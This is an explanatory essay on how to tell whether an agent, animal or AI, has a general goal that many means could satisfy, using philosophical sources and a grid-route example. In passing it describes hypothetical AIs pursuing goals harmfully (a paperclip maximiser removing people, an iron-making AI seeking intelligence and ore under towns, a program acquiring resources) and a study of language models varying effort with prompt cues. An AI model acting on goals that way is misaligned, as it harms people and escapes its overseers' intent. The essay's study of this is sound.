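# General Goals and Task-Specific Objectives: How to Tell Whether an Agent Has a Goal It Can Satisfy in Many Ways

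## What separates a general goal from a task-specific objective

A general goal is a goal to bring about an outcome, such as having food or shelter, and any means of producing that outcome would satisfy it. A task-specific objective ties an agent to one procedure or one narrow setting and gives it no guidance outside that. The distinction comes up in the philosophy of action, animal behaviour and artificial intelligence because the two kinds of agent can behave identically until something unusual happens. For example, a creature that wants food and a creature that runs through a feeding routine both end up fed, but their behaviour differs once the routine stops working.

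A harvesting arm beside a conveyor belt swings down every four seconds, closes its gripper and drops whatever it holds into a crate. It collects apples as long as they come along the belt. When the belt is empty, the arm keeps closing its gripper on air, and an apple lying ten centimetres to the left does not change its motion.

A frog does better than the arm because it can aim at moving prey. But *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin et al., 1959) reports that a frog chooses food only by its size and movement, and will starve surrounded by food that isn't moving.

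Gunther, Shoemaker and colleagues (2015), in *Grizzly Bears*, reviewed 124 years of records and counted more than 266 species that grizzlies in the Yellowstone area eat. The grizzlies kill elk, graze on clover, peel trees for the inner bark, and dig up whole meadows to catch pocket gophers and eat the roots the gophers have stored. When trout or pine seeds run short, they can usually switch to something less rich that is easier to find. Other bears got food from people. The National Park Service's *50 Nifty Finds #46* describes bears that stopped cars on the park road in 1919 to beg for candy and peanuts (the roadside beggars that its captions identify are black bears). It also describes bears that broke into five shops in the autumn of 1929, including one that carried off a sack of sugar.

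Counting an animal's habits is not enough to tell a general goal from a large set of habits. The list of 266 food species covers a whole population of bears over more than a century, so it does not show that any one bear wants food in general. Bears with forty fixed routines each, one for each food on their range, would leave much the same record. Their stopping of cars is more interesting, because no bear inherited a routine for it. But tourists rewarded the behaviour with peanuts, and an animal can learn a trick without understanding its purpose.

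### Goals, means and satisfaction conditions

An agent's goal is what it is trying to bring about. Its means (or method, or route) is whatever it does to bring that about. A goal's satisfaction condition is what has to be true of the world for the goal to be met. Tooming describes desires similarly in *Desire's Own Reasons*, where a desire for *x* is satisfied if and only if *x* obtains.

It can be hard to say exactly what *x* is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She wants to drink some soon, so getting a cup without drinking it, or drinking one ten years from now, wouldn't normally satisfy her. Even drinking tea soon might not satisfy her if the tea were stale or contained arsenic. Likewise, an owl that wants a vole probably wants to eat it soon. A stated goal can also be more exact than the goal the agent had. In *True Believers*,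 Daniel Dennett (1981) imagines a customer who orders baked beans, and the waiter asks him how many. The customer had no number in mind, but once he names one, he has a stake in getting it. So an agent's own statement of its goal is evidence about the satisfaction condition, but it can mislead.

For a hungry bear, the condition is presumably something like a full stomach, or enough fat for the winter, and it isn't specific to elk or cars. The harvesting arm's behaviour best fits the condition that its gripper closes every four seconds, which the arm meets perfectly on an empty belt. The apples were its builder's goal. A system's design objective is what someone built, trained or selected it to do, and a system can serve that objective without having any such goal itself.

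An agent pursues a final goal at least partly for its own sake, and an instrumental subgoal only because it helps with something else. The bears in the Yellowstone shops climbed to the highest shelves only to get the jam. We would expect a subgoal to lapse once it stops helping. A bear that kept climbing shelves after the jam was gone would be much stranger, and closer to the arm.

### Beliefs, desires and the intentional stance

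Philosophers usually explain action with the belief-desire model, in which better beliefs help an agent get what it desires but cannot give it a desire. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2020) adopts a version in which an agent desires *p* if it has a disposition to take "whatever actions it believes are likely to bring about *p*". This definition leaves the means open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Janet, who would like a yellow mango and is therefore ready to go to the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on which she thinks will work. A simpler version, which requires only a disposition to act so as to bring *p* about, implausibly implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. The version with beliefs also faces a counterexample from Dennis Stampe, in which a tennis player believes that a certain serve will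 make her double fault and, out of nerves, serves that way, though she has no desire to double fault. Other critics think that the model requires too much of agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports the view that organisms as simple as bacteria act towards goals without representing them.

An agent can fail because it lacks information or because it lacks the goal, so it is hard to tell why a frog starves when surrounded by motionless food. The frog may want food but be unable to see it, or it may have no goal beyond snapping at small moving things. Lettvin and colleagues left both possibilities open, writing that a frog either can't see motionless things in any detail or takes no interest in them. Watching more frogs starve would not settle the question, because both explanations predict the same behavior. Someone would have to get the information to the frog through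 another channel and see whether it ate.

Dennett offers a way to attribute goals to an agent without examining its internal workings. An observer can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, which he calls the physical stance, or from what it is designed to do, which he calls the design stance. The design stance is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. When neither is practical, the observer can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People do this when they say a chess computer won't take the knight because it can see that it would lose a rook. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires consists in nothing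 more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. This doesn't make a lectern in a lecture hall a rational agent, he argues. Someone could say it stays put because it wants above all to remain at the centre of the civilised world, but everyone already knew it would stay put, so the attribution predicts nothing new.

Most defenders of the belief-desire model are realists in the sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Predictive success is not enough for them, and they credit an agent with a desire only if it has internal states with the right content. But Dennett's stance picks out a kind of pattern that realists should also care about, in which the result stays fixed while the means vary. A general goal is a pattern of this kind. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict from physics alone every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders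 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians have missed a real pattern if they don't see that countless other finger movements, or a different broker altogether, would have placed the same order.

A household thermostat mostly lacks a general goal. Dennett notes that the same control mechanism, with different attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states concern heat. Jebari and Lundborg make a similar point about an air conditioner. Sunlight on the thermometer will switch the cooling on in a room that is already too cold, and the thermostat will never close the blinds in a room that is too hot. Dennett then imagines engineers adding to the device. They give it an eye that can spot shivering occupants and let it choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer, and check the weather stripping. Each addition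 gives the device more ways to warm the room and leaves fewer other jobs it could do, until an observer can hardly describe it as anything but a system for keeping that room warm.

### Productive desires

Jebari and Lundborg define a desire's productivity as "the extent to which it can direct behavior in a diverse set of situations". A productive desire typically works by combining with beliefs to produce new desires suited to the situation. In their example, a hungry rabbit comes to believe that there is some tasty salad nearby, and the hunger and the belief together produce a desire to eat that salad. If the rabbit had come across clover instead, the same hunger would have produced a desire for clover.

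Jebari and Lundborg contrast the rabbit with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself. They say AlphaZero desires to organise the pieces on a chessboard into a winning position. This desire can produce others, such as the desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but only ones that concern the board. They deny that AlphaZero has the more productive desire to win chess matches. If it had that desire and adequate beliefs about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

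The example proves less than it seems to, because AlphaZero can only output moves. It has no way to invite anyone to a game and no beliefs about people, so we would expect no invitation whatever it wanted. The lectern argument is better. Crediting AlphaZero with a desire to win matches predicts no move that the narrower description fails to predict. Jebari and Lundborg follow Dennett in attributing desires only where this helps with prediction, so they can reject the wider desire.

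A desire can have low productivity because it applies only inside one domain, like AlphaZero's, or because its content is extremely specific, like the thermostat's instruction to send one signal when it receives another. A desire that sounds modest can still be productive. "Maximise the number of paper clips" sounds no grander than "win at chess", but an agent with enough beliefs could act on it almost anywhere. Jebari and Lundborg point out that this might come to include getting rid of people who stood in the way.

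What counts as a *diverse* set of situations? Jebari and Lundborg borrow a measure from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. Pick a situation at random from the set, find the other situation most like it, and note how unlike the two are. The larger that gap is on average, the more diverse the set:

diversity of *S* = the average, over every *x* in *S*, of the distance from *x* to its nearest neighbour in *S*

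This explains why AlphaZero counts as narrow despite the enormous number of positions it can handle, since nearly every chess position has a close neighbour. But if we take the measure literally, an agent can become less general by learning something new. Suppose an agent can act in two situations 10 units apart, for a diversity of 10. It then learns to handle a third situation, 1 unit away from one of the others. The distances to the nearest neighbour become 1, 1 and roughly 10, so the average drops to about 4. It is also unclear how many units should separate a chessboard from a kitchen. Productivity works well enough as a rough ordering, in which a dog ranks above a thermostat, but nobody knows how to measure it as a quantity.

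### Generality and skill

The generality of an agent's goals is separate from its ability to achieve them. Jebari and Lundborg reserve the word "intelligence" for this ability, which they describe as the ability to change the world in accordance with one's desires. AlphaZero is superhuman at the one thing it does. A cat is very general because its desires direct it in all sorts of situations, but it isn't exceptionally capable in any of them.

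People confuse general goals with task-specific objectives because they are used to judging other people, whose goals are general. Suppose someone is asked to collect apples from a tree, can't reach them, and fails to notice a ladder nearby. She seems unintelligent, and reasonably so, because she was asked to get the apples and could choose how. A robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck also seems unintelligent, but only if we assume it is trying to clean the room. Jebari and Lundborg describe its real instruction as closer to turning at a random angle whenever it bumps into something, and it may be following that perfectly. So when an agent appears to fail, it may be pursuing a general goal badly or a narrow objective well. Success is equally ambiguous, so a high score on a task is weak evidence of what the system was aiming at.

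In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton distinguish specialist agents, which train for one domain and are often more accurate and reliable within it, from generalist agents, which can adapt to many tasks and environments. "Generalist" here refers to breadth of ability, which is different from having a general goal. A system with a hundred abilities and a fixed procedure for each would be a generalist in something like their sense, but it would have no general goal.

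A policy is the rule, learned or written, that determines what a system does in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a system is trained with numerical feedback, called a reward, so that actions leading to higher scores become more likely. Chai and Railton give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which played large numbers of games against itself, kept track of wins and losses, and developed policies that guided its moves across a huge range of positions.

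A policy can look as if it contains a goal. Jebari and Lundborg discuss a game described by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a computer steers a character through a maze, earns reward when the character saves sheep, and loses the character if a wolf catches it. Tegmark concludes that the computer acquires a desire to preserve its life. Jebari and Lundborg reply that it has only learned which sequence of moves scores best, and that it would not avoid a different predator in the same maze. They may well be right about a simple learner, but they did not run a trial with a different predator, which could answer the question.

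AlphaZero was a natural example for an article from 2020. Language-model agents now raise the question most sharply. These are language models that run in a loop with tools, acting, seeing the result and acting again. In Chai and Railton's illustration, a user asks for a cinema ticket for a certain evening. Without further prompting, the agent looks up what is showing, reads reviews, considers what the user has liked before, and buys the ticket. The user supplied the end, but nobody specified those steps. In the version of their paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton write that people still supply most of the goals of such agents, while the agents have latitude over plans and subgoals. Neither the rabbit nor AlphaZero combines wide freedom over means with an end given from outside in a sentence of English.

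### The steps of a judgement

Deciding whether an agent has a general goal takes several steps. The hungry rabbit can serve for all of them.

1. State the goal as an outcome and leave the means open. "The rabbit eats this salad" is too narrow; "the rabbit is no longer hungry" might do.
2. Trace the goal to its source. Natural selection gave rabbits their hunger, whereas a machine's apparent goal may belong to its designers or its user. (Jebari and Lundborg's argument that a narrow agent cannot turn itself into a general one belongs here.)
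3. Block the usual means. Fence off the salad and see whether the rabbit finds some other way to eat, preferably one that nobody had thought of beforehand.
4. Change what the outcome is worth. If the rabbit has just eaten its fill and still works away at the old route to the salad, the behaviour looks more like habit than hunger.
5. Measure how well the goal explains the behaviour, and compare it with duller explanations, such as a list of habits.
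6. Weigh the verdict. The results may pull in different directions, and what holds for a rabbit looking for food in a meadow may not hold for the same rabbit in a laboratory.

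## Stating the goal so that it can be tested

Stating a rabbit's goal as an outcome is harder than it looks, because the statement can be too broad or too narrow. "The rabbit is no longer hungry" leaves the means open, but it is too broad, since a fever can also take away a rabbit's appetite and a hungry rabbit doesn't want a fever. "The rabbit eats this salad" is too narrow because it leaves out other food the rabbit wants. With either mistake, the later steps would test for the wrong goal.

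### The open-endedness test

Under the open-endedness test, a goal is general only if it could be met by means that nobody listed in advance and the agent would try such means. The first condition is easy to satisfy. Many unlisted means would put apples in the harvesting arm's crate, such as a passer-by carrying them there in a bucket. The arm fails the second, much more demanding condition because it would not try any of these means.

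The "list" covers whatever a designer wrote into the agent and whatever evolution, training or practice has added. A fair test needs a situation in which nothing on the list works but something off the list does. The agent must be physically able to do what works, and must have the information it needs or a way to get it. Otherwise a failure might only show that the agent lacked information, as with the frog. The agent doesn't have to succeed. A rabbit that digs at a fence, tries the corners and gives up has still shown that it was trying to reach something on the other side.

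People who write planning programs have a precise way of leaving the means open, which Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) set out in *Goals vs. Rewards*. A state is the set of facts that are true at some moment, and a goal *G* is a set of facts that should be true at the end. Let *I* be the starting state, and let Γ(*I*, π) be the state that results from carrying out a sequence of actions π. Then π is a plan for the goal if

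Γ(*I*, π) ⊇ *G*

The final state has to contain every fact in *G*, and it can contain others. *G* doesn't include π, so any sequence that ends in such a state satisfies the goal.

Rani and colleagues call an objective underspecified if it allows courses of behaviour other than the one the designer has in mind. Underspecification is a defect if the designer needs a robot to take one particular path, but we should expect it in a general goal. They also warn that specifying too much may stop the system from finding a creative solution.

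### Three kinds of breadth

A goal can be broad because many outcomes satisfy it, because many means lead to those outcomes, or because it guides the agent in many situations. Hunger is broad in all these ways, which makes them easy to run together. Other cases pull them apart:

| Case | Outcomes that would do | Means | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog catching prey | Many: any small moving animal | One: a snap | Only where prey moves |
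| Hedgehog defending itself | One: it stays unhurt | One: it rolls into a ball | Many: foxes, dogs, cars |
| Chess program | Many: any winning position | Many: countless sequences of moves | One: a chessboard |
| Owner looking for a lost dog | One: that dog comes home | Many: posters, phone calls, a trail of sausages | Many: wherever the dog might be |

The hedgehog uses its one method almost anywhere, even in front of a car, where it is useless. The dog's owner will accept only one outcome, getting her own dog back, but her goal is still general because she would try things she had never thought of before the dog ran off. The open-endedness test is about means and situations, so a goal can pass it even if only one outcome would satisfy it.

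An agent that knows very little can seem to have a narrower goal than it does. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg imagine a machine called Iron Ore AI, which wants to produce pig iron from iron ore. It starts with few beliefs and limited intelligence, so its makers take it for a specialised machine. As it improves, it works out that greater intelligence would help it make iron, and that a lot of ore lies under towns. Its goal was just as broad before it learned this, but no test of its early behaviour would have shown that.

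### Six routes across a grid

A small example shows how an agent can have many means without having open-ended means. Take a grid of nine squares, three by three. An agent starts in the top left square, food lies in the bottom right, and the agent can move one square at a time up, down, left or right. A shortest route takes four moves, two to the right (R) and two down (D), in any order. There are 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6 such orders:

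RRDD, RDRD, RDDR, DRRD, DRDR, DDRR

RRDD and DDRR keep to the edge of the grid. The other four go through the centre.

Three agents differ in what they store. The one-route agent stores only RDRD. The table agent stores all six routes and takes the first one on its list that is clear. The planner stores no routes, only a map of the squares and a record of where the food is. It searches outwards from its own square until it reaches the food, then follows the path it found. As long as nothing changes, all three reach the food in four moves, and an observer could not tell them apart.

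When the centre square is blocked, the one-route agent moves right, then down into the obstacle, and doesn't reach the food. The table agent skips the four blocked routes and goes round the edge. The planner also goes round the edge. On this evidence, the table agent seems to have the goal of reaching the food just as much as the planner does.

The next change is to move the food. If only the food moves, to the top right corner, the table agent will set off on RRDD and walk over it, which looks like a pass. A better trial starts the agent in the top right, puts the food in the bottom left, and gives each agent the new positions. Every shortest route then needs two moves to the left, and no stored route contains any. All six stored routes would take the table agent off the grid, while the planner would still find a route to the food.

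The table agent coped with the blocked centre because two of the six routes in its list still worked. Blocking the centre is therefore a misleading test of open-endedness when used alone. If the food moves, the table agent has no way of using that information.

With a bigger table, the table agent could do as well as the planner in every arrangement of a three by three grid. There are 72 ways to put the agent and the food on different squares, and 128 ways to block some, all or none of the other seven, so a table with 72 × 128 = 9,216 entries would cover every arrangement, with some entries reading "no route". But the agent would fail again if someone added a fourth column.

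### When the policy itself becomes the goal

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discusses a similar pair of agents in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018). Both play noughts and crosses perfectly. One uses minimax, which works out the best move from the rules by assuming that the opponent will also play its best move. The other looks up its move for each position in a table. If the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly, but the table player loses to almost anyone.

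The table player could be said to have a goal, which is to make the moves in the table, and it pursues this goal under any rules. Shah excludes goals like "the particular policy" and "pick actions that start with the letter A", but admits to not knowing how to draw the line in theory. The second example also shows why we shouldn't look only for an inner search process. A program could search through all its options for one that begins with A, and we still wouldn't want to say that it was trying to achieve anything.

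One reader of the essay suggested that a goal must not depend on how things are represented, for instance on their names. This rules out the letter A example, because the program would stop advancing if "advance" were renamed "go forward", even though the action's effects would be the same. It doesn't rule out the policy, because "right, down, right, down" describes real movements, which renaming wouldn't change.

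A better way to deal with the policy is to test the suggestion. The goal that best fits the harvesting arm is closing its gripper every four seconds. Suppose someone ties the gripper open with string. If the arm had this goal, we would expect it to try to remove the string, perhaps by rubbing it against the edge of the belt. Instead, it only strains against the string every four seconds. The arm has no other way to pursue even the goal that fits it best, so calling it a goal doesn't help us predict anything new, as with Dennett's lectern.

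This allows for people whose goal is to carry out a procedure. A dancer who wants to waltz may push back the furniture, find a partner and change her shoes, though none of these actions is part of the waltz.

Inefficiency can also suggest that an agent is following a procedure. Suppose an agent always crosses the open grid by moving right, down, left, down, right, right. Its first three moves take it to the square just below the start, which it could have reached in one move. Rani and colleagues show that no goal, in their sense, makes a route with an avoidable detour the shortest plan. The only goal that fits this route perfectly is one that mentions the route. An agent might also take detours because it plans badly, so a detour is a reason to run a trial but can't replace one.

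### Goals that anything would meet

They also show that a reward function, which assigns numbers to actions and states, can make even a route with a detour optimal. Their proof uses a function that gives zero for everything, so all routes score the same and all are optimal. The proof is correct, but we learn nothing about the agent from it.

Richard Ngo's example of a rock raises the same problem. If behaving like a rock counts as a goal, rocks achieve it in deserts, in rivers and on the moon, so they would score very well for breadth of situations. The open-endedness test excludes the rock because nobody can set up a fair trial for it, which would need a situation where the rock's usual behaviour fails to meet the goal and something else would work.

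A goal can be nearly trivial even when it doesn't look trivial. An agent that wanders around the open grid, moving at random to adjacent squares, will always find the food given enough time. Aimless movement therefore meets the goal "gets to the food eventually", and a tester who sets no time limit will learn very little.

With a limit of four moves, the wanderer succeeds only if it takes one of the six shortest routes. A corner square has two exits, the middle square of a side has three, and the centre has four. Each of the two edge routes therefore has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/36, and each of the four centre routes has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/72, for a total of 1/9. When the centre is blocked and the wanderer chooses only among open squares, every square has two exits, and the wanderer's chance rises to 1/8. The obstacle that defeats the one-route agent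 slightly helps the wanderer, which has no goal, because it removes some wrong turns. Getting round an obstacle once or twice is therefore weak evidence of a goal unless the tester knows how often an aimless agent would do the same.

### Wanting a boat and wanting that boat

Ruling out empty goals still leaves the question of what exactly an agent wants. In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that "I want a sloop" can mean two things. There may be a certain sloop, a kind of sailing boat, that the speaker wants. Or the speaker may want "mere relief from slooplessness", and then other sloops would do too. With ∃*x* for "there is some *x* such that", the difference is in where the ∃*x* goes:

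- A certain sloop: ∃*x* (*x* is a sloop, and I wish that I have *x*)
- Some sloop or other: I wish that ∃*x* (*x* is a sloop, and I have *x*)

Quine calls wanting a certain sloop relational and wanting some sloop or other notional. A lion hunt in Africa is usually notional, but it is relational if the hunter is after a particular lion, such as one that escaped from a circus. The obvious way to tell which kind of desire someone has is to offer a substitute. A man who wants some sloop or other will take a different one at a fair price, while a man who wants his late father's boat won't. His refusal doesn't show that his goal lacks generality, since he might go to extraordinary lengths to get the boat he wants.

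Quine also warned that the description an observer uses may not match the one in the agent's mind. In his example, Ralph suspects that a man in a brown hat is a spy. He would sincerely deny that a man he once saw at the beach is a spy, because he doesn't realise that they are the same man. Quine says that wishing and striving work like believing in this respect. A similar problem arises in the grid. "The food" and "the bottom right corner" originally picked out the same square, so an agent heading there could have been after either. Moving the food to another square can help show which one the agent was after.

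All of this can apply to animals that have no language. Quine was willing to describe a mouse's fear of a cat in an English sentence, a practice he called "unnatural without being therefore wrong".

### Wanting more than the words say

Someone who wants a sloop, but no particular one, probably still doesn't want a sunken one, just as Nora, who wanted tea, didn't want stale tea. Delia Graff Fara made this point about desires in general in *Desires, Scope and Tense* (2003). In Fara's example, David wants to catch a fish, but catching a scrawny, diseased guppy wouldn't satisfy any of his desires. On Fara's account, "David wants to catch a fish" can be true because he has a more specific desire, perhaps to catch a healthy fish big enough for dinner, which he can satisfy only by catching a fish. *Underspecifying Desires* (2023) takes the similar view that what someone is said to want may be necessary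 but not sufficient for satisfying the desire.

The natural objection is that David did get what he wanted and was disappointed with it. Fara accepts that this happens, as when people get their wish and find that it has awful consequences. But she can suppose that David wants a sizeable, healthy fish and has no desire that the guppy would satisfy. It still seems true to say that he wants to catch a fish.

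That argument depends on intuitions about what we would say, and other philosophers have disputed them. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, argue from what people are disposed to do, which is more useful here, because nobody can ask a rabbit about its choice of words. Their main example is Millie, who is eating a chocolate chip cookie and wants to drink some milk. She knows that the only milk in the fridge has gone off. Nothing stands between her and the fridge, and she stays where she is. The argument then runs:

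1. If drinking any milk at all would satisfy Millie's desire, she would be disposed to do whatever she believed would lead to her drinking milk.
2. She isn't disposed to drink the spoiled milk, though she believes it is the only milk she can get.
3. So her desire is not one that any milk would satisfy, even though she does want to drink milk.

A critic could say that Millie is disposed to drink it, but that her wish not to be sick holds her back. People do sometimes hold back for this kind of reason, like Grant and Phillips-Brown's Portia, who would love to buy a Porsche but doesn't because it would ruin her. But they have another example that answers the critic better than Millie's does. Trina's neighbour has put up a full-size plastic replica of Michelangelo's *David*, and she wants a tree planted by tonight to hide it. The only trees available are bonsais. Someone offers to plant one,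 at no cost to her and out of her way. Trina doesn't mind whether it gets planted. She has no competing desire to hold her back, yet she still has no inclination to get the bonsai planted.

A general goal can be fulfilled in many ways, but not by everything that fits its wording. When an agent ignores an option that seems to fulfil its goal, the tester should find out why before concluding that the goal is narrow. The tester can remove the effort and risk, as Trina's visitor did, and see whether the agent then accepts. If it still doesn't, the option may, like the bonsai, fit the wording of the goal without fulfilling it.

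### Excuses, lists and levels of description

If we narrow an agent's goal whenever it refuses something, we can explain away any failure. When the harvesting arm ignores an apple lying ten centimetres to the left, its maker could say that it wants only apples directly below it on the belt. Why is that a worse explanation than saying that Millie wants only fresh milk?

An exception is fair when it concerns what the agent would end up with, and suspect when it concerns only the movements the agent would have to make. The spoiled milk lacks everything Millie likes about milk, such as its mild taste and smooth texture. The exception also lets us predict other cases, since we would expect her to turn down sour milk in a café and accept fresh milk from a neighbour. The apple on the left, however, would be just as good in the crate as the apples on the belt. It differs only in how the arm would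 have to get it.

Stating the goal as a list of methods causes a different problem. Someone who has watched a bear for a year could say that its goal is to dig up roots, or kill an elk, or beg from a car, and so on for everything it did. This list fits the record perfectly, but the observer could have written a list to fit any other record equally well. The remedy is to finalize the list before the trial. If the bear then feeds itself in a way that isn't on the list, the hypothesis "the bear wants food" has predicted something that the list did not.

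Lists can also contain too much. Grant and Phillips-Brown point out that whenever Millie drinks fresh milk, it is also true that she drinks fresh milk or sprains her ankle. Her successes therefore fit both descriptions equally well. But she doesn't try to sprain her ankle, even when that would be much easier than finding milk. An observer therefore has to check which options the agent passes up as well as which ones it pursues.

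The hardest of these problems to avoid is choosing the level at which to describe the goal, because anyone who wants a particular verdict can probably find a level that gives it. If we describe the table agent as trying to reach the bottom right corner, it does well when someone blocks the centre, but if we describe it as trying to get food, it fails when the food moves. A rabbit described as trying to get "this salad" fails when the salad runs out, but it does much better if we describe it as trying to get "food". If we describe it as trying to stay healthy, it may fail again, since pet rabbits will eat sugary treats that make them ill.

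No rule determines the correct level of description in advance. Before running any trials, a tester can write down a description of the goal and the behaviour that would count against it, then use the same trials to test slightly more general and slightly more specific descriptions. If the rabbit leaves the empty salad patch for some clover, that rules out "this salad" as the goal but not "food". If it then prefers the sugary treat to the hay, that counts against "staying healthy". Other people can check the resulting claim about which description held up under which changes.

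### Can a finite agent pass?

Every real agent has a finite repertoire. A rabbit has only so many muscles and neurons, and a computer has only so much memory. In principle, someone could list everything an agent could ever do. The agent would then have no means that weren't on the list, so no agent could pass the test.

This objection changes the purpose of the list. The test concerns the means that the agent was already prepared to use. An ideal observer could compile a complete catalogue of routes, but that wouldn't put the routes into the agent. The planner can produce only a finite number of routes on any given grid, but nobody had to supply them. There are 6 shortest routes between opposite corners of a three by three grid, 20 on a four by four grid and 48,620 on a ten by ten grid. A table of routes has to grow with the grid, while the planner needs a bigger map but no new instructions.

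Someone with enough patience could fill in a table for any grid, but goal-directed behaviour would have gone into making it, as one reader of Shah's essay noted about the noughts and crosses table. Whoever wrote the 9,216 entries had to find the routes first, and the table agent would cope only with what its maker had thought of.

Generality therefore comes in degrees, and the planner's is limited. It can handle blocked squares, moved food and wider grids. But if the food is behind a door that opens with a push, the planner won't reach the food, because its map has only open and blocked squares. A rabbit might well do better by digging under the door. Quine called the boundary between those who wish for something and those who don't quite "undeniably a vague and obscure affair", and there is no reason to expect a sharper boundary here. It is more useful to say which changes an agent can handle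 and how much they differ from anything it was prepared for.

That distance depends on the agent's past as well as on the trial. A fence across the usual path is new to most wild rabbits, but a laboratory rabbit may have grown up with someone moving the fences every morning, so finding the gap could be another routine for it.

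## Tracing where a system's goal comes from

An agent's past also affects whose goal its behaviour serves. A laboratory rabbit that finds the gap in a fence every morning may be looking for food, or it may be repeating a routine its keeper taught it for visitors' entertainment. The behaviour looks purposeful either way, but in the second case the purpose may be entirely the keeper's.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes a system's design objective from any goals that the system itself has. His example is insects, which can maintain complicated societies because they evolved the right instincts, without understanding what a society is. He thinks that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, programs that learned to play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, can probably also win without understanding what winning is or how their moves lead to it.

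A system's own objectives may conflict with what its developers wanted. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that such a system may still behave helpfully, because helpful behaviour can serve its objectives too. To trace a goal, a tester has to consider who or what might have supplied it, work out what would satisfy each candidate goal, and look for a situation in which each would require different behaviour.

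### Designers, trainers and users

The harvesting arm is an easy case because the only goal involved is its builder's. A trained system is harder to judge because its developers reward results and let training determine the procedure.

Suppose developers reward a program whenever it solves a maths problem, and all it can do during training is think about the problems. Ngo asks whether such a program would aim to get the answers by any means or only by thinking. The first goal is far more general, since it could lead the program to acquire more computers or hire a mathematician. But a program with either goal would have earned the same reward throughout training, so training can give a program a goal without determining how general that goal is.

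A language-model agent's goal often comes from its user, which makes the source easy to find. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* describes agents that pursue goals specified in ordinary language and store them in a form that people can read. The stored text might show that the user wants a cinema ticket, but it is harder to tell whether the agent itself wants the user to have one.

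*Do LLMs Have Desires?* tests whether language models do better work when it would bring about outcomes they say they prefer. Models report such preferences when, for instance, they choose between options that save different numbers of lives. In the experiment, models could vary the quality of their work, and the quality changed when the prompt urged them to make an effort, gave them a role to play or contained signs that the task was harmful. It didn't change when better work would bring about an outcome they had said they preferred. Their effort therefore depended much more on these features of the prompt than on their stated preferences. They could still have a goal they hadn't stated, such as doing what the prompt asks.

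The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise a proposal by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that a thing has no mental states of its own if another agent's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. A marionette may move exactly like a person who wants to cross the stage, but each movement happens because of what the puppeteer believes and wants about that movement. The ticket-buying agent isn't a puppet in this sense, because its user wants a ticket but has no beliefs about which links the agent will click. A robot vacuum arguably isn't a puppet either, since nobody has any beliefs about which way it will turn next, so passing this test is far from enough to show that a system has a general goal.

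### Plankton, ants and natural selection

An animal has no designer who could tell us its goal. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright says the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them fairly constant, which experimenters can establish by using artificial lights. He says its function, meaning the benefit that led natural selection to favour it, is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

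Okasha corrects the biology. Light is the main cue for the plankton's movements, but oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit. The leading hypothesis is that the movements help them avoid predators. Wright's distinction still holds, because we would expect a lamp to move the plankton even in a tank without predators.

We learn less from the lamp about whether the goal is general. An animal that followed the rule "sink when it's bright, rise when it's dim" would behave just as Wright describes, yet be no more flexible than a thermostat. To show that it had a general goal of constant light, an experimenter would have to stop it from sinking and see whether it looked for shade.

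Wright also thought that a behaviour's function could be a further consequence of its goal, but Okasha is less convinced. Suppose a behaviour leads to a result *g*, which leads to a benefit *c*. Then *g* has helped the animal too, so either could count as the function, and the choice is partly a matter of convention. Goal and function differ more clearly when the benefit merely accompanies the goal. The corrected plankton example may not fit this perfectly, since dim water presumably helps to hide the plankton. A tester still has to find out whether they are responding to the light or to the danger.

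The benefit can even go to another animal. Okasha describes ants infected by a liver fluke, a parasite that has to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening an infected ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass and clamps on with its jaws, which makes a sheep more likely to eat it. Natural selection explains the climb, but the climb benefits the fluke. A biologist who assumed that everything the ant does helps it survive and reproduce would not understand the climb.

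Biologists often talk as if a behaviour's function were the animal's goal. They might say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha thinks this way of talking is useful as long as the animal's traits mostly serve one overall end, but doesn't think the bee really wants anything, because its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. Similarly, reproductive success explains why rabbits get hungry, but it doesn't follow that a rabbit will look for other ways to have more descendants.

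### Does a thermostat want anything?

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg credit thermostats and robot vacuums with very narrow desires, such as the thermostat's desire to switch on the air conditioning at a certain reading. They deny that the thermostat wants a comfortable room or that the vacuum wants a clean one.

Ngo agrees that the vacuum isn't trying to clean the room, and concludes that it is better not to attribute any goals to it. We can say that its makers designed it to clean rooms, which is Dennett's design stance, and saying that it also has the goal of following its instructions adds no information. Ngo also objects that a definition loose enough to attribute desires to thermostats will attribute them to rocks too.

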